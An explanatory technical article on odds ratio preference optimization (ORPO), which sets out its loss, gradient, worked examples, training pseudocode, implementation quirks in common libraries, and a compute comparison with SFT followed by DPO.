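# Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO): Instruction Tuning and Preference Training in One Stage

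## Background: supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and the two-stage pipeline

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model, which means adjusting an already trained model so that it answers requests well. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), of the South Korean university KAIST, introduced it in March 2024 in *ORPO*, and the conference version appeared that November at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions in one training run and teach it which answers people prefer in a second. ORPO does both in one run by adding to the ordinary supervised loss a small penalty that compares the odds of a preferred answer with the odds of a rejected one. Judging from the evidence whether one run can replace two requires some familiarity with the usual two-stage process.

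### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model.

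A base model is good at continuing text but may not answer questions well. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. The base model, LLaMA-13B, gave "increasing the money supply" three times, with small additions. Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment.

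Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the step that turns the first kind of model into the second. The training data consist of prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each example answer. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $y_{<t}$ the answer's tokens before position $t$. Suppose the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.04, so the loss is $-\log 0.04 \approx 3.22$, and the unlikely third token accounts for 2.30 of it. Hong and colleagues divide the sum by $m$, which gives 1.07 here and keeps long answers from having larger losses just because of their length. The sum usually runs over the answer only.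 For example, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, computed the loss on the assistant's turns of a dialogue and used the user's turns only as context.

### Preference pairs and DPO

SFT needs someone to write good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better. Each such judgment yields a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for "win" and $l$ for "lose").

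The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these pairs to fit a separate reward model that scores answers. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting far from its state after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to this training problem has a closed form. One can therefore write the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities and train on the pairs directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

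Their method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It computes a log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ for each answer, and its loss compares the log-ratios of the two answers in a pair:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained gives to the whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, which is a frozen copy. The log-ratio therefore measures how far training has moved an answer's probability from its starting point. The factor $\beta$ scales the difference between the two log-ratios, the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs.

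At the first step the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the model then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used in their DPO runs. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move much further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount, so it is tied less tightly to the reference model.

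The reference model is normally the SFT model, so the pipeline has two stages, and SFT has to finish before DPO can begin. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model because the answers in a preference dataset typically come from some SFT model, and the reference should resemble the model that produced them. When that model is not available, they run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference.

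SFT also matters to DPO because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. DPO alone does not prevent this, so it helps to start from a model that already writes acceptable answers.

### Datasets and tests

Three datasets recur in the experiments on ORPO:

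- HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to converse with language models and to pick between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness part they picked the better answer. In the harmlessness part they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer, so the other one counts as chosen. *RLTHF* (2025) puts the training set at 161,000 pairs.
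- UltraFeedback has no human labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Preference training uses a "binarized" version, which keeps two of the four answers as a pair.
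- UltraChat contains about 1.5 million dialogues of several turns. Ding and colleagues generated them with two instances of ChatGPT, one of which played the user. There are no rejected answers, so the dataset serves for SFT.

The tests are these:

- AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. A judge model compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer, and the win rate is the average probability with which the judge prefers the tested model. AlpacaEval 1 uses GPT-4 as judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as baseline. In AlpacaEval 2 the stronger GPT-4 Turbo fills both roles, and scores run far lower.
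- The length-controlled win rate is a correction to AlpacaEval 2. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term for the model, one for the difference in length between the two answers and one for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate for answers of equal length.
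- MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, among them writing, math, coding and roleplay. GPT-4 grades the answers on a scale from 1 to 10.
- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected them from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, twice, with the order swapped.
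- IFEval, by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Strict accuracy takes the answer as it stands. Loose accuracy also accepts an answer that passes once the program has stripped markdown emphasis or the first or last line. Either can count single instructions or whole prompts.

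All of these except IFEval use a language model as judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But language model judges tend to favor long answers. In one test, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

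Even with a strong judge, answer length can have a large effect on a leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues ran the GPT-4 Turbo baseline against itself on AlpacaEval 2 with different instructions. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Controlling for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a model whose length-controlled win rate still moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed. A training method that makes answers longer can therefore look better than it is, especially on the raw win rate.

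MT-Bench has a different limitation. It separates good models poorly. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and found that the confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, but for only 22.6% on MT-Bench. A gap of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore probably weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### What the supervised loss leaves out

The NLL loss used in SFT measures only the probability of the example answer. If that example is the chosen answer of a preference pair, the rejected answer does not appear in the loss. Hong and colleagues argue that SFT therefore has no mechanism for penalizing the rejected answer, which is where their case for ORPO starts.

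The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so when training raises the probability of the correct next token, other tokens must lose some. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores, and an NLL step lowers the score of every token except the correct one, in proportion to the token's current probability. This acts as a kind of penalty, but only at positions inside the chosen answer. A rejected answer soon diverges from the chosen one, and from then on its tokens follow text that is not in the training data. How their probabilities change depends on how the model generalizes. If training on the chosen answers makes helpful-sounding dialogue more probable in general, the rejected answers will become more probable too, because they are mostly the same sort of dialogue.

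Hong and colleagues checked this in a pilot study. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open base model, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers during training. The two rose together, and at times the rejected answers had the higher log-probability, although the model had never trained on them.

Hong and colleagues conclude that SFT moves the model into the right domain, here dialogue, but fails to teach it to tell good dialogue from bad. Both conclusions seem fair, though the evidence comes from one small model on one dataset. One would also expect a strong effect on HH-RLHF, because the two answers in a pair reply to the same conversation and both come from language models. The result does not by itself count against the two-stage pipeline, since DPO separates chosen from rejected answers after SFT. The pilot shows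 that some part of training has to make rejected answers less likely, but not whether that should happen during SFT or after it.

Adding a penalty to the supervised loss was not a new idea. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had used one against repetition. When their model, trained with NLL alone, always picked the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, draws up a set $\mathcal{C}^t$ of unwanted tokens at each position and adds a term for them:

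$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; - \; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The first term is the usual NLL for the correct token $x_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30, so the penalty is large mainly when the model gives an unwanted token a high probability. Welleck and colleagues defined the unwanted set as the tokens that had already occurred in the text, excluding the correct next token. The resulting models produced less repetitive text, and human raters preferred their output.

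That method works for repetition because a simple rule can list the offending tokens. No such rule exists for unhelpful or rude answers, because each word may be harmless on its own. A preference pair removes the need for a rule by including a complete example of what to avoid, and Hong and colleagues based their penalty on the whole rejected answer.

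## The ORPO loss and what it removes from training

### From token probabilities to an odds ratio

To penalize a whole answer, ORPO needs one number for how probable the model finds that answer. The obvious candidate is the product of the token probabilities, but the product shrinks with every token. For an answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.7 per token, it is about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Hong and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities over the answer's $m$ tokens and take the exponential of the average:

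$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/m}$$

This length-normalized likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The token probabilities of the earlier three-token answer multiply to 0.04, so its $P$ is the cube root of 0.04, or about 0.34. $P$ is also the reciprocal of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. A $P$ of 0.5 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

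The notation is easy to misread because most papers use $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of the whole answer, not the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The two can rank answers differently. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.7, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −0.9. The log-probabilities of the whole answers are then −140 and −90, so the rejected answer is far more probable because it is shorter. The geometric mean is higher for the chosen answer, at 0.497 against 0.407.

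The next step turns $P$ into odds, and then divides the odds of the chosen answer by those of the rejected one:

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{OR}_\theta(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

It is safer to read the odds as a score per token, which rises from zero without limit as $P$ goes from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues explain that odds of $k$ make the model $k$ times more likely to generate the answer than not to generate it, which would be right if $P$ were the probability of the whole answer. But $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A 100-token answer with a $P$ of 0.5 has odds of 1, yet the model would write that exact answer about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

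The odds differ noticeably from $P$ only because of the length normalization. Without it, $P$ would be the probability of the whole answer, which is normally so small that $1 - P$ is practically 1. The odds would then essentially equal the probability, and the odds ratio would be an ordinary probability ratio.

The preference part of the loss is minus the log-sigmoid of the log odds ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \text{OR}_\theta(y_w, y_l)\big) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)$$

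The right-hand form follows from the definition of $\sigma$ and is easier to interpret. When the two answers have equal odds, the term is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. It falls toward zero as the chosen answer's odds increase relative to the rejected answer's, and grows without limit as they decrease.

The full loss adds this term to the supervised loss on the chosen answer, with a weight $\lambda$, and averages over the preference pairs:

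$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}\big]$$

If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the negative log-likelihood per answer token, it equals $-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, so the loss for a pair depends only on the $P$ of each answer. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the open base models Mistral (7B), 0.2 for Llama-2 (7B) and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B). Larger values of $\lambda$ generally separate the two answers more strongly.

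The paper is a more reliable source for the signs in the loss than Hong's blog post *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*. The post puts a minus sign in front of the whole expectation and drops the one inside $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$. That works only if $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-likelihood, but the post describes it as the negative log-likelihood. As written, the formula would train the model to make the chosen answers less probable.

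### A worked example

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a mean log-probability of −0.7 and the rejected answer one of −0.9.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| $P$ | 0.497 | 0.407 |
| Odds | 0.986 | 0.685 |

The odds ratio is 0.986 / 0.685 = 1.44, and its logarithm is 0.365. The sigmoid of 0.365 is 0.590, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log 0.590 = 0.527$. The supervised loss is 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 0.7 + 0.053 = 0.753, of which the odds-ratio term makes up 7%.

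The next table keeps the chosen answer at −0.7 and varies the rejected one.

| Rejected answer, mean log-probability | Odds ratio | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ | Total loss, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.941 | 0.794 |
| −0.7 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.769 |
| −0.9 | 1.44 | 0.527 | 0.753 |
| −1.5 | 3.43 | 0.256 | 0.726 |
| −3.0 | 18.8 | 0.052 | 0.705 |

Between the first row and the last, the rejected answer goes from more probable than the chosen one to far less probable, but the total loss drops by only 0.09. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability from −0.7 to −0.6 lowers the supervised loss by 0.1. At this $\lambda$, the loss is mostly the ordinary SFT loss with a small correction.

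### One training step

In pseudocode, a step on a batch of $B$ preference pairs looks like this:

```
# B prompts x, each with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l
sequences = [x + y_w for every pair] + [x + y_l for every pair]
logits    = model(sequences)              # 2B sequences in one call

token_lp  = log_softmax(logits), read off at each actual next token
mean_lp   = average of token_lp over the answer tokens of each sequence
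lw, ll    = mean_lp[:B], mean_lp[B:]      # log P, chosen and rejected

nll       = -lw
log_or    = (lw - ll) - (log1p(-exp(lw)) - log1p(-exp(ll)))
l_or      = -log_sigmoid(log_or)

loss      = mean(nll + lam * l_or)
compute gradients of loss, update the model
```

The line for `log_or` uses the fact that the log odds are $\log P - \log(1 - P)$. The code already has $\log P$ and gets $\log(1 - P)$ from `log1p`, which computes $\log(1 + z)$ accurately when $z$ is close to zero. EasyDeL, an open-source training library, uses the same expression (Zare Chavoshi, 2025, *Source code for easydel.trainers.odds_ratio_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*).

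This form keeps the calculation accurate when $P$ is very small, where an error would hardly matter anyway. Errors are more dangerous when $P$ is close to 1, which can happen with a very short answer or one that the model has memorized. If $P$ rounds to exactly 1, the code takes the logarithm of zero and the loss becomes infinite. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens only when $P$ is within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, any $P$ above roughly 0.998 rounds to 1. It is therefore worth doing this part of the calculation in 32 bits, or switching to `log(-expm1(lw))` for large $P$.

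Another possible mistake is to sum the token log-probabilities instead of averaging them. In Zare Chavoshi's code, the function that reduces an answer to a single log-probability can return either the mean or the sum over tokens, and it returns the sum by default, so the ORPO step has to select the mean explicitly. With sums, two 100-token answers with log-probabilities of −0.7 and −0.9 per token would differ by 20 instead of 0.2. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ would be about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the penalty for this pair would nearly disappear. For a pair ranked the wrong way round by the same margin, it would be 20.

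Pairs with identical answers are useless to the loss because their odds ratio is always 1, and pairs with an empty answer cause a division by zero when the loss averages over that answer's tokens. Hong and colleagues removed both kinds. They also dropped examples with prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, and cut or padded every sequence to 1,024 tokens for HH-RLHF and 2,048 for UltraFeedback.

Users who rely on the defaults in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, will train somewhat differently from Hong and colleagues. *ORPO Trainer* lists defaults of 1,024 tokens for the whole sequence and 512 for the prompt. The default learning rate is $10^{-6}$, whereas Hong and colleagues used a maximum of $8 \times 10^{-6}$.

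### Does the supervised loss cover the prompt?

The odds-ratio term covers only the answers, but implementations can differ on whether the supervised loss also trains the model to predict the prompt. Hong and colleagues describe the supervised loss as the conventional language modeling loss on the reference tokens, which is consistent with either choice.

In EasyDeL, Zare Chavoshi's code, the two parts of the loss use different sets of tokens. The odds-ratio term uses labels that can leave out the prompt, while the supervised loss uses every input token except padding, including the prompt. According to Hugging Face's documentation, TRL also prepares labels that hide the prompt. The documentation describes the supervised loss as running "over chosen responses" but does not specify whether it uses those labels. As EasyDeL shows, the supervised loss can include the prompt even when such labels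 exist.

Including prompt tokens in the supervised loss changes the effective strength of the penalty. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and its answer has 100. If the supervised loss averages over all 400 tokens, each answer token has a weight of 1/400 instead of 1/100, while its weight in the odds-ratio term stays the same. Relative to the supervised loss on the answer, the penalty is then four times as strong at the same $\lambda$. Two experiments with $\lambda = 0.1$ may therefore differ in effective penalty strength, especially on data with long prompts.

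### Lambda under other names

TRL calls $\lambda$, the weight of the odds-ratio term, `beta` and sets it to 0.1 by default. Hugging Face notes that the original code calls it `alpha`. ModelScope's *Best Practices for ORPO Algorithm*, a guide to another training library, also uses `beta`, with the same default.

TRL's DPO trainer also has a `beta` that defaults to 0.1, but there it is the $\beta$ of the DPO loss (Hugging Face, *DPO Trainer*). A higher value keeps the model closer to the reference model in DPO, while in ORPO it strengthens the penalty on the rejected answer. A user who wants gentler preference training would therefore raise `beta` in DPO and lower it in ORPO.

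The meaning of `beta` can vary even within one library. EasyDeL's description of its ORPO settings puts `beta` inside the sigmoid, while Zare Chavoshi's code multiplies the log-sigmoid by `beta`. For the worked example with `beta` at 0.1, the preference term would be 0.675 under the description and is 0.053 in the code.

The names in TRL's training logs need some care as well. Here are the values for the worked example, with `beta` at 0.1 and a supervised loss on the answer only:

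| Name in the log | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `nll_loss` | supervised loss | 0.700 |
| `log_odds_chosen` | log odds ratio | 0.365 |
| `log_odds_ratio` | log-sigmoid of the log odds ratio, or $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ | −0.527 |
| `rewards/chosen` | `beta` times the chosen answer's mean log-probability | −0.070 |
| `rewards/rejected` | the same for the rejected answer | −0.090 |
| `rewards/margins` | difference between the two rewards | 0.020 |

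The log odds ratio is logged as `log_odds_chosen`, not `log_odds_ratio`. The "rewards" are log-probabilities multiplied by a scaling factor. In DPO's logs, the same reward names refer to changes relative to the reference model, so rewards from the two methods are not comparable.

### No separate SFT run, no reference model

Unlike SFT followed by DPO, ORPO needs neither a separate SFT run nor a reference model. A method can remove one of these without removing the other. SimPO, another preference method, has no reference model, but developers normally apply it to a model that has already been through SFT. TRL lets users add a supervised loss to the DPO loss, with weights of their choice. Training a base model this way would take one stage but still use a reference model.

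Dropping the SFT run saves its computation and the work of choosing a checkpoint from it. There are also fewer settings to tune, though $\lambda$ is still one of them. Hong and colleagues used a different value of $\lambda$ for each of their three larger base models, even though they write that they had to set only the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

The drawback of ORPO is that every training example needs a rejected answer, while a separate SFT run can use a dataset such as UltraChat, which has none. With ORPO, the model has to learn both how to follow instructions and which answers people prefer from the preference pairs. A developer with plenty of good example answers but few pairs would have to leave out most of the examples, create rejected answers for them, or bring back the SFT run.

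DPO compares each answer's probability with its value under the reference model, where training starts, so its loss begins at 0.693 for every pair. ORPO has no reference model and compares the two answers with each other. If the rejected answer starts with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the chosen one with −0.7, perhaps because the rejected answer uses more predictable phrases, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ begins at 0.941. It falls below 0.693 only once the chosen answer is more probable per token than the rejected one, whereas DPO's loss falls below 0.693 as soon as the gap starts to narrow. Without a reference model to limit how far the model drifts, ORPO relies on the supervised loss to keep the chosen answers probable.

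### Forward passes and memory

A forward pass runs a text through the model to get its token probabilities. Hong and colleagues count four per batch for DPO, because the trained model and the reference model must each process the chosen and the rejected answers. ORPO needs two. TRL joins the chosen and rejected answers into a single call because, according to Hugging Face, this is faster under FSDP, a technique that splits a model across several GPUs. The amount of text stays the same, so the comparison with DPO still holds.

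ORPO halves the number of forward passes but reduces total computation by less than half, because training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The frozen reference model needs no backward pass. Counting one forward pass over one answer as one unit, a DPO step takes 4 + 4 = 8 units per pair and an ORPO step takes 2 + 4 = 6, which is 25% less. Both TRL trainers also use gradient checkpointing by default, which saves memory by repeating the trained model's forward pass during the backward pass. This adds 2 units to each step, so DPO takes 10 units and ORPO takes 8, which is 20% less.

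Hong and colleagues give no figures for memory, but a rough estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters is simple. In standard mixed-precision training with the AdamW optimizer, each parameter takes about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimizer keeps

Training a 7B model with ORPO would take 112 GB. DPO also needs a frozen reference model, whose weights add 14 GB at 2 bytes each, for a total of about 126 GB. ORPO would therefore use 11% less memory. Both methods also need memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the relative saving is probably smaller. Hong and colleagues trained their 7B models on four A100 GPUs. Split evenly among them, the reference model would add 3.5 GB to the 28 GB already on each GPU.

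In LoRA training, ORPO saves the forward passes that DPO runs through the reference model, but usually almost no memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices called adapters, so the 14 GB of weights take up most of the memory for parameters. A second copy of the weights for the reference model would roughly double that, but DPO can usually do without one because switching the adapters off turns the model back into its own reference.

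Even in full fine-tuning, DPO does not have to keep the reference model loaded. The reference model is frozen and the training pairs are fixed, so its log-probabilities never change. TRL has an option, off by default, that computes them for the whole dataset before training starts and then frees the model's memory. For 61,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, the stored result is 122,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte at 4 bytes each. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists the technique as a way to save GPU memory in DPO. The TRL version does not work with datasets that stream in during training, or with variants of DPO that update the reference model as they train.

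With this option, a DPO training step needs about as much memory and computation as an ORPO step. DPO still requires the SFT run and a single pass of the reference model over the data. ORPO's remaining advantage is therefore mainly that it skips the SFT run, and the size of that advantage depends on the number of epochs.

The following table gives the total compute per preference pair in the same units, assuming answers of equal length and no gradient checkpointing. An SFT epoch takes 3 units per pair because it processes only the chosen answer.

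| Training plan | Units per pair |
|---|---|
| SFT for 1 epoch, then DPO for 1 | 11 |
| ORPO for 1 epoch | 6 |
| SFT for 1 epoch, then DPO for 3 | 27 |
| The same, with reference log-probabilities computed in advance | 23 |
| ORPO for 10 epochs | 60 |

If each stage runs for one epoch, ORPO uses a little over half as much compute as the two-stage pipeline of SFT and DPO. But Hong and colleagues list general settings of one epoch for SFT, three for DPO and ten for ORPO, although they say they trained their Mistral models for a single epoch. At the general settings, ORPO uses more than twice as much compute as the pipeline. To use less, it could run for at most four epochs, or three if DPO computes its reference log-probabilities in advance.

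## The gradient: what each training step pushes up and down

Training follows the gradient of the ORPO loss, so the loss's value is a poor guide to what the model learns. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters increases. Each training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of the loss, so a term $-\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ in that gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up, and a term $+\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ pushes the rejected answer's probability down. The coefficient of each term determines how hard it pushes.

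### Deriving the gradient

Let $P_w$ and $P_l$ be the length-normalized likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers. The odds-ratio term is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma(z)$ with $z = \log \text{OR}$, so by the chain rule its gradient is the derivative of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ with respect to $z$ times the gradient of $z$.

The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, so the derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-(1 - \sigma(z))$. For $z = \log \text{OR}$, the part in brackets is

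$$\delta = 1 - \sigma(\log \text{OR}) = \frac{1}{1 + \text{OR}}$$

The other part is the gradient of the log odds, $\log P - \log(1 - P)$. Since $\nabla_\theta P = P \, \nabla_\theta \log P$, the gradient of $\log(1 - P)$ is $-\frac{P}{1-P} \nabla_\theta \log P$. Subtracting it gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{P}{1-P} = \Big(1 + \frac{P}{1-P}\Big) \nabla_\theta \log P = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P}{1 - P}$$

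The log odds ratio is the difference between the log odds of the two answers, so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\delta \cdot h, \qquad h = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1 - P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1 - P_l}$$

The supervised loss per answer token is $-\log P_w$. Adding its gradient gives the gradient of the full loss for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda \delta}{1 - P_w}\Big) \nabla_\theta \log P_w \; + \; \frac{\lambda \delta}{1 - P_l} \nabla_\theta \log P_l$$

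The factor $\delta$ scales the gradient of the odds-ratio term. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer has much higher odds than the chosen one, 0.5 when the odds are equal, and close to 0 when the chosen answer has much higher odds. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the training step is therefore almost the same as in ordinary SFT on the chosen answer.

DPO has a similar switch, but it depends on how the answers' probabilities have changed relative to the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that the DPO gradient multiplies the difference between the two log-probability gradients by a single factor, so the upward and downward weights are always equal. In ORPO they differ because the supervised loss adds 1 to the upward weight, and dividing by $1 - P$ gives the more probable answer the larger share of the preference term. Replacing the odds ratio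 with a probability ratio would remove these divisions.

Putting a factor $\beta$ inside the sigmoid changes how quickly $\delta$ shrinks as the odds ratio grows. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, add this factor to ORPO, replacing $\delta$ with $\beta / (1 + \text{OR}^\beta)$. In the original version, an odds ratio of 18.8 reduces $\delta$ to a tenth of its value at equal odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new term is still at 85% of its own value at equal odds, so training keeps separating pairs that the original loss would barely push further apart.

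### Errors in the published gradient

Hong and colleagues give the gradient as $\delta \cdot h$, without the minus sign, because their derivation starts from $\log \sigma$ instead of the loss, $-\log \sigma$. The EMNLP version has the same error in the main text and the appendix. A training step that used this formula would make the chosen answer less probable and the rejected one more probable. The error probably never affected a model, since training software computes the gradient automatically from the loss.

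The March 2024 preprint also omits a minus sign from the gradient of $\log(1 - P)$, but the next line of the derivation is written as if the sign were there. The EMNLP version restores the sign.

The preprint also wrongly states that dividing by $1 - P$ amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low. The factor $1/(1 - P)$ grows with the likelihood, from 1.05 at $P = 0.05$ to 2 at $P = 0.5$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$. Hong and colleagues corrected "low" to "high" in the EMNLP version. By then, *Exploring Applications of State Space Models and Advanced Training Techniques* (2024), a paper on recommender systems, had already repeated the passage with both the missing minus sign and the word "low".

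Both versions add that the division speeds up learning of the chosen answers as their likelihood increases. This holds for the factor $1/(1 - P_w)$ alone, but $\delta$ shrinks at the same time. The product of the two is

$$\frac{\delta}{1 - P_w} = \frac{P_l}{P_w + P_l - 2 P_w P_l}$$

When $P_l$ is below 0.5, this product falls as $P_w$ rises. For a rejected answer with $P_l = 0.407$, it falls from 1 when $P_w$ is near 0 to 0.69 when $P_w$ is near 1. The product rises with $P_w$ only if $P_l$ is above 0.5, which means an average log-probability above −0.69 per token. In Hong and colleagues' plots for OPT-350M and Mistral 7B, the rejected answers have averages below −0.69. The odds-ratio term therefore usually pushes the chosen answer up less as that answer becomes more probable.

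### How minor the penalty is

In the worked example, the chosen answer has $P_w = 0.497$ and the rejected one $P_l = 0.407$. The odds ratio is 1.44, so $\delta = 1/2.44 = 0.410$. Dividing by $1 - P_w = 0.503$ gives 0.814, and dividing by $1 - P_l = 0.593$ gives 0.691. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are

- upward on the chosen answer: $1 + 0.1 \times 0.814 = 1.08$
- downward on the rejected answer: $0.1 \times 0.691 = 0.07$

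Ordinary SFT on the chosen answer would give it a weight of 1 and the rejected answer a weight of 0. Hong and colleagues argue that a "minor penalty" on the rejected style is enough for preference training, and here the penalty is about a sixteenth of the upward push on the chosen answer. The odds-ratio term also strengthens that upward push by 8%, so slightly more than half of the term's effect is extra SFT. At $\lambda = 0.25$, which they used for Phi-2, the weights for the same pair would be 1.20 and 0.17, a ratio of seven to one.

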